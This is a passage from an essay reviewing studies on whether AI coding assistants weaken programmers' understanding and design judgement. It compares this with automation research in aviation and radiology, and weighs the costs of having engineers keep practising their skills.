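That study, *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), is the closest recent experiment to Shen and Tamkin's. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program by hand, produced another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then put small faults into all three programs, such as adding one to a number or changing a condition, and asked the participants to find them. The participants hadn't known about this task beforehand, so they had no special reason to study their code.

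| Code | Faults found | Average time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People understood AI-assisted code less well than their own but much better than a stranger's. The difference between AI-assisted code and their own only just reached statistical significance when Oertel and colleagues combined speed and accuracy. AI also saved about ten minutes of programming, while the search took only half a minute longer. That seems worthwhile for programs this small. It might not be for the shop's payments code, where an engineer has to understand how dozens of files fit together, but the experiment didn't test anything so large.

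Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they found 59% of the faults in their handwritten code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students. Those with AI scored 89% on the coding tasks, and those without it scored 69%. But immediately afterwards, only 48% of the AI users could accurately recall a line from their own submission, compared with 85% of the others. In a later test, 41% of the AI users couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others.

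Engineers seldom need to recite a line of code, so these results matter mainly as a sign of how closely people paid attention. They also concern knowledge of one program, not the ability to judge new designs.

### Courses, contests and months of use

Experiments that last about an hour may exaggerate the harm, because people can adjust how they use AI over a whole course. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies with a total of 1,069 programming students. Students who had learned with AI did much better when they could also use it in the final test (Hedges' g = 0.76). When they couldn't, they did about as well as students who had learned without it (g = −0.06, with a margin of error from −0.36 to 0.24).

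These courses produced no clear gain or loss in unaided skill. The average loss can't plausibly have been as large as the loss of about 0.74, on a similar scale, in the Trio trial. One likely reason is that students had weeks to practise and an exam to prepare for, whereas the people learning Trio were hurrying through a task that had little to do with their jobs. The studies also differed a great deal, so AI may have helped in some courses and done harm in others even though the average was near zero.

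Only one of these sources, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), follows programmers over several years. It tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for habits AI would be expected to produce: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer quick corrections.

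After ChatGPT's release, among most users, those who showed more of this pattern improved slightly less: a one-standard-deviation difference went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Users who had reached one of two elite contests, where supervisors enforce a ban on AI, showed no clear slowdown. Among those who had started in the AI era and reached the university contest, a stronger shift towards the pattern went with higher team scores, though this could just about be chance. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to help them practise and exclude those who use it in place of practice.

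That fits the split among the people learning Trio, but the measure is ambiguous because contestants who are improving also solve more problems at the first attempt. Among the finalists, the pattern may therefore partly reflect talent. Codeforces doesn't supervise its contests, so some users could have raised their ratings by using AI during them, which would hide a loss of skill. Contest problems also have definite right answers, unlike most choices of architecture.

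The better evidence on professionals with skills to lose comes from outside software. Yao describes a three-month experiment with practising patent lawyers, who then did a task without AI. The senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed those who hadn't. The junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but their scores were more often either good or poor, possibly because some had learned from the AI while others had relied on it to do the work. In a call centre, staff who had been using an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it.

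Both results are evidence against the idea that AI quickly makes people worse at their jobs. But three months is a short time, and the call-centre staff were learning standard replies, which are easier to learn from AI than the judgement an engineer needs to choose a database.

### What programmers say about their own skills

Researchers have studied experienced developers mostly through self-reports. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June and later interviewed 20 of them. Technical debt is the future cost of design shortcuts taken now. In the survey, 64.2% selected skill degradation as a people-related problem they had experienced with AI-generated code, and the same percentage selected reduced understanding of the code.

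The same share, 64.2%, said that AI had significantly helped them learn new things, so at least 39 of the 137 respondents must have reported both significant learning and skill degradation. These answers are compatible, since a developer can learn a new database system while getting worse at tracking down faults. But respondents were choosing from a list of problems, and some may have been thinking of their colleagues' skills rather than their own.

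The survey also can't separate deskilling from never having learned the skills. More than a quarter of the respondents had worked in software for two years or less, so they started when AI assistants were already common. If they feel less able to solve problems alone, they may never have learned how. Jahan and colleagues acknowledge that the answers don't establish any measurable change in ability.

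Almost 90% of the respondents said they always or often verified AI-generated code before using it. But most people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment who missed a planted fault had also checked the code. The amount of code also limits what checking can achieve. One interviewee had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and, after two weeks of review, still hadn't reached every file.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers that August and interviewed 53 of them. Osmani and Faye quote the phrase "paradox of supervision" from this study. The engineers disagreed about how serious the loss of coding skills was. One said, "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer", but expected the skills to come back if they were needed. Another had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and a third engineer thought that testing ideas faster had sped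 up their learning. Some occasionally solved problems without Claude to maintain their skills.

A senior engineer said they could tell what a good answer looked like because they had learned software engineering "the hard way", and that they would worry more if they were junior. The first operators of Bainbridge's automated plants had also learned the work by doing it themselves. Several people also noticed that juniors now took their questions to Claude. Juniors may get better answers that way, but they miss some of the design arguments with senior colleagues that, according to Griffith, help engineers absorb taste.

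Most of the engineers still kept high-level design and decisions requiring "taste" for themselves. But between February and August 2025, the share of Claude Code use that involved designing or planning code rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. If engineers maintain their taste by making design decisions, this shift matters more than how much code Claude writes. The increase doesn't show that they were thinking less about design, because an engineer can plan with Claude and still make the decisions.

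Developers at Microsoft gave a more hopeful account. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) asked 331 of them what AI let them do that they couldn't do before, and 36.9% described work they previously couldn't do. They reported learning new skills and writing down standards they had kept only in their heads, so that AI could follow them. However, the wording of the question favoured positive answers, and doing something new with AI doesn't show that a person could do it without help. In Maier and colleagues' analysis, the students lost their advantage when they no longer had the tool.

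### Why self-reports are weak evidence

Oertel and colleagues measured both how well participants thought they understood code and how many faults they found in it. Of the 33 participants, 18 rated their understanding of their handwritten and AI-assisted code the same, but the group as a whole found fewer faults in the AI-assisted code. One participant said the unseen code was easier to follow because a person had written it, but AI had generated that code too.

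The ratings had some value. People who rated their understanding higher tended to find faults faster, and in the Trio trial, the participants without AI correctly reported that they had learned more. But these people were judging code they had written within the past hour or two. A developer who wonders whether her judgement of architecture has declined since 2023 has to compare it with her memory of what it used to be, using the same judgement that may have declined.

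A programmer may not see her decline in her results either, because better agents can hide it. People can also misjudge effects that are much easier to notice. Anthropic's study cites METR's finding that experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up, which they could have checked by timing their work.

Anthropic's survey wasn't anonymous, and the respondents worked for the company that sells Claude. That probably encouraged them to praise it, which makes their admissions of lost skill somewhat more believable. But people with strong opinions were also more likely to volunteer, so these admissions can't be used to estimate how many engineers are losing skill.

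### A proposed loop from less coding to weaker review

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used practitioners' opinions to build a theory, rather than to measure how common a problem is. They collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, and had language models pick out the relevant ones and label the claims in a random sample of 3,100. From these labels they worked out, largely by hand, how 26 factors might affect one another. Part of the theory is a loop:

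1. Agents produce more code than people can read carefully, so developers spend less time coding and their reviews become shallower.
2. With less coding, and less useful feedback on the code they do write, developers' coding skills weaken.
3. Their reviewing weakens too, because it depends on knowing how to write code, and because a shallow review teaches the reviewer little.
4. The next reviews catch less, and the developers understand less of the program they are reviewing.

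A team could interrupt the loop at several points. Some practitioners say that reviewing agents' code carefully has trained them to notice subtle bugs, so deep reviews might maintain this skill, which shallow reviews erode. But according to the theory, reviewers who leave the details to agents and review only intentions and architecture will gradually lose their understanding of the program, even if they pay close attention. If so, the shop's engineer couldn't keep her taste in architecture just by reading good summaries of it.

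The theory's creators call it proposed rather than validated. Thousands of people can repeat the same worry without having measured anything, and some of the documents may be advertising or AI-written. Their own GitHub data also complicate the theory, because the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones. Another study they cite found that individual reviewers commented less and approved more over time. Both findings could be true, since more pull requests can get a review while each review becomes less careful.

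Nobody has yet measured the whole loop. Oertel and colleagues' results suggest that writing a program helps people find faults in that program. The loop depends on the broader idea that regular coding makes people better at reviewing code they didn't write. Ekrem made much the same claim, which remains untested.

### The missing study of architectural judgement

None of these studies measures architectural judgement in the same developers over several years. Such a study may exist, but reviewers of the field have also found little research on experienced developers. Maier and colleagues' search returned more than 10,000 records up to December 2025, and all ten learning studies that met their criteria were about students. They counted only exam results as learning, so they could have missed a study of architecture, but they also call for long-term research on deskilling in experienced developers.

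*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) offers a general explanation for such gaps. Controlled studies can measure whether people are gaining a skill, but only on a small scale. Usage records cover huge numbers of people but show the skills they are using, not the ones they are forming. For example, an agent's logs could show that the shop's engineer approved 400 designs this year, but not whether she could have chosen well between two of them on her own.

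To test developers' design judgement directly, researchers could show them pairs of designs from old projects every year and ask them to pick, without using AI, the one that had turned out to be easier to change. The researchers would need new pairs of similar difficulty each time, and would have to know how easy each design had been to change. They would also need to record how much code each developer still wrote and how many design decisions each still made, because both kinds of practice might affect judgement.

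Finding people to compare with AI users would be harder. In an early pilot for the Trio trial, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. A trial that forbids AI for years is hardly realistic if people won't give it up for an hour of paid work. Researchers could instead compare developers who use AI in different ways, but the more skilled ones might choose the better ways, as they may have done in the Trio trial.

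Software companies also kept no score of their engineers' design judgement before coding agents arrived, so there is no baseline comparable to the Polish doctors' detection rates from before AI. Any testing that starts now will include developers who have already worked with agents for a year or more.

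## Trials of ways to keep judgement in practice

A company can try to keep its engineers' judgement in practice before it knows how much of it they have lost. It could have them design something by hand every month, or write down their own choice before they read the agent's. Researchers have tested similar measures on people watching simulated engines, on school students and on radiologists. Since 2013, regulators have also urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand, though researchers have tested this much less.

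### Ten minutes of manual work

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a short period of manual work makes people better at supervising a machine. In three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. The system sometimes missed a malfunction, and the participants had to catch it.

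One group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then handed it back to the automation. In another group, people took over only if they had been catching too few failures. For everyone else, the task stayed automated throughout. Afterwards, both groups that included a manual period caught significantly more of the system's failures than before.

A paper in Morrison's *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (1993), a US Navy collection, gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The 18 participants, who weren't pilots, caught about 35% of the failures in the first 40 minutes. The paper reports that the manual spell brought a benefit of "about 62%". That could mean that the new detection rate was about 62%, or that the old rate rose by 62%, to about 57%. People who monitored the engines entirely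 by hand in an earlier experiment caught just over 75%, so ten minutes of manual work seems to have closed at least half of the gap. Experienced pilots caught more failures at the start, and they also improved.

The manual spell probably restored attention rather than skill, because 40 minutes is too short a time to forget how to read an engine display. The benefit also faded, but detection stayed above its original level for longer in another group that had two manual spells, one in the second session and one in the third.

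A later attempt to extend this work did not find the lasting benefit. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, gave 27 students repeated five-minute spells of manual control and compared them with 27 who had none. Students given manual spells caught more malfunctions while doing the task by hand, but the improvement disappeared when the automation came back on. The spells may have been too short. Each group was also split across three levels of automation reliability, leaving only nine students in each combination, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

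Switching automation on and off frequently may harm performance. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, the automation of the steering task switched on and off between three and ten times in 20 minutes. Early results suggested that people did worse the more often it switched, though the effect was smaller when they chose when it switched.

Giving people that choice would also avoid some resentment. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) warns that people who value their manual expertise may not accept a computer that decides when they take over. But deciding for themselves gives them more work. A system that hands back control only when someone's performance drops has to measure performance quickly, and even in military tasks this can take many minutes. The shop's engineer might approve a bad database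 design and not find out for a year, so her company would probably have to schedule her practice in advance.

Reviews of this research are fairly positive. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US nuclear regulator, concluded that automation which adjusts to conditions generally improved performance and, on limited evidence, helped operators recognise failures. Johnson, in *Teaming with Technology*, pooled studies from 2000 to 2025 and found lower workload and moderate gains in performance and safety. But many of these systems take work away from people when they are busy. Practice adds work, so these results are weak evidence about whether practice would help.

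### What regulators ask of airlines

In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration sent airlines a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, because flight data had shown an increase in manual handling errors. The agency recommended that airlines let pilots fly by hand at suitable times, such as when they had little else to do. That November it also published a rule on pilot training, but airlines didn't have to comply until 2019.

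Three years after the alert, the FAA hadn't determined whether airlines were giving pilots more chances to fly by hand, according to an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). The FAA had no way to find out how often pilots flew by hand, although it estimated that they used automation for 90% of flight time. The auditors expected opportunities for manual flying to shrink further as airports adopted procedures that rely on automation.

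The audit also cites a 2010 study that could have served as a baseline. Pilots needed 4 out of 5 to meet the agency's standards for manual flying, but their average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs. Testing a similar group several years after the alert would have shown whether pilots' skills had improved, though not whether the alert was the reason.

By May 2017, the FAA had added several manual exercises to the training it requires, according to its alert *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017). They include flying without reliable airspeed readings and recovering from a stall, two things the crew of Air France 447 failed to do. For ordinary flights, the FAA only advises airlines to encourage manual flying, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival. It also tells them to avoid quotas, such as ten hours a month, "unless based on scientific evidence".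 That suggests the agency knew of no good evidence for any particular number.

The FAA's more recent guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), says airlines should identify suitable opportunities for pilots to fly by hand and stay proficient. It isn't legally binding either. So the agency requires some practice in training but leaves most practice on real flights to airlines and their captains.

The kind of practice matters as well as the amount. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study could still fly by hand, but many lost track of where they were without the flight computer. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but follows a route the computer planned gets little practice at navigating. Similarly, an engineer who hand-codes a design that an agent chose would get little practice at choosing designs.

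### Facts without a recommendation

A company can keep the machine but change the information it shows people. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues (2007) in which participants picked the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and chose a friendly unit to engage it. Some saw a list of possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units. Others saw a recommendation, given as a ranked list, the three best options or the single best one.

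When the advice was right, recommendations improved accuracy more than the facts alone did and made people faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell drastically with all three kinds of recommendation but not with the facts alone. The fall was larger when the system was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60%, probably because people trusted the more accurate system more.

An agent could likewise tell the shop's engineer how often each team changed its tables last year, and which code reads them, without recommending a design. She would then have to practise making the choice herself. But if the agent's recommendation would have been right 95% of the time, withholding it could produce worse databases on average. The agent would also still influence her by selecting which facts to give her.

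### A tutor that withholds the answer

An experiment on school students gives the clearest evidence that the form of help affects what people learn. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In each of four sessions, the students practised mathematics problems and then took an exam on the same material without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with their textbook and notes, with an ordinary chat assistant based on GPT-4, or with a restricted tutor based on the same model. Teachers helped prepare the tutor, which gave hints and avoided stating the answer.

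| Help during practice | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Restricted tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

If students without AI had scored 30 out of 100 in practice, these gains would mean scores of about 44 and 68. The students with the ordinary assistant didn't notice that they had learned less, which is another reason to distrust engineers' reports of their own skills.

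The restricted tutor avoided the harm, but students who used it did far better in practice and not clearly better in the exam. It tended to give hints rather than answers, but the researchers had also supplied it with the correct solution to each problem and with common mistakes, whereas the ordinary assistant often got the problems wrong. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the hints from the effect of better information.

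These students were learning something new, so the harm was a failure to acquire a skill. A junior engineer at the shop is in a similar position. If she asks where to store the payments data, a restricted agent might ask her which team changes its tables most often, and wait for an answer. The experiment didn't test whether the same treatment would help a senior engineer keep her judgement.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

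People can also commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people who chose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some saw an AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. Taken together, these three designs reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

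Following fewer wrong suggestions doesn't help if people also reject more of the right ones. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first surprisingly took no longer, but they were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

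So committing to an answer first seems to make people more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. It may still be valuable if somebody else combines the answers. An estimate the engineer wrote before reading the agent's summary should share fewer of the model's errors, which makes it more useful in a combined forecast. A colleague could then weigh the two, so the forecast wouldn't depend on how well the engineer adjusts her own view. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment adjusted theirs badly.

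### Remedies for software teams

Programmers have suggested many ways to stay in practice, but with little evidence that they work. Faye recommends periods without AI and Osmani advises juniors to build something by hand, but neither reports a trial. Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally work without Claude to stay in practice, but nobody has compared their judgement with that of colleagues who always work with it.

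Required explanations have slightly more support. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the people who asked for explanations did better in the quiz, but they had chosen to ask. The experiment with the restricted tutor is more convincing because students were randomly assigned to use it, though solving school mathematics problems is very different from choosing a database.

No published trial seems to have tested whether experienced engineers keep their taste by writing down a design decision before an agent generates the code. The practice has some advantages even if it does not preserve taste. If the shop's engineer writes "separate databases, because the payments tables will change every month" before the agent starts, she can apply her judgement while the design is still easy to change. Her note also records a forecast, which she can check a year later by counting how often the tables changed.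 Few engineers get such feedback now. The owners can add their preferences to the note, such as how much they would pay to avoid a wrong stock figure.

A company with many teams could test this fairly cheaply. It could pick half of its design decisions at random and have the engineers write their own choice first for those. Planting a few bad designs in both halves would measure how well the engineers review. Finding out whether the habit preserves their unaided judgement would take years, and the company would have to assign whole teams to it.

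### When practice pays for itself

Practice costs a company output now and pays only when somebody's judgement is needed. Suppose the shop's engineer spends 200 hours a year designing and building things without agents, and each hour costs the shop $100 in lost output. Her practice then costs $20,000 a year. Suppose also that she catches 65% of the agents' bad designs if she practises and 40% if she doesn't. These percentages are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Practice pays for itself if a missed bad design costs the shop more than

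```
cost of practice / (bad designs per year × extra share caught)
```

With one bad design a year, that is $20,000 / (1 × 0.25), or $80,000. The table assumes agents make 50 major design decisions a year.

| Agents' failure rate | Bad designs | Practice pays if each missed one costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4 a year | $20,000 |
| 2% | 1 a year | $80,000 |
| 0.5% | 1 every 4 years | $320,000 |

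As agents improve, practice becomes harder for an ordinary software company to justify. Each hour without them also means losing more output, which raises the figures in the last column further. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a manager who cancels the practice will probably see three or four years of higher output before anything goes wrong, and may have left by then. The practice would still be worth paying for at a bank or a hospital, where one bad design could cost millions.

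Practice could be more worthwhile if the shop makes more major decisions or shares the cost with other companies. If better agents lead the shop to make 500 major decisions a year, a failure rate of 0.5% produces 2.5 bad designs a year, and practice pays for itself once a missed one costs more than $32,000. That assumes the engineer can review ten times as many designs just as carefully, which is doubtful. If one engineer in good practice reviews the major decisions of four similar shops, each shop pays a quarter as much.

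Cheaper practice is easier to justify. If the engineer spends an hour writing down her own choice before each of the 50 decisions, the cost falls to $5,000 a year. If this raised her detection rate by the same 25 points, it would break even with one $80,000 mistake every four years. If it raised the rate by only five points, it would take an average of 1.25 such mistakes a year to break even. And if the benefit vanished as soon as the agents took over again, as it did for Jones's students, the practice would never pay for itself.
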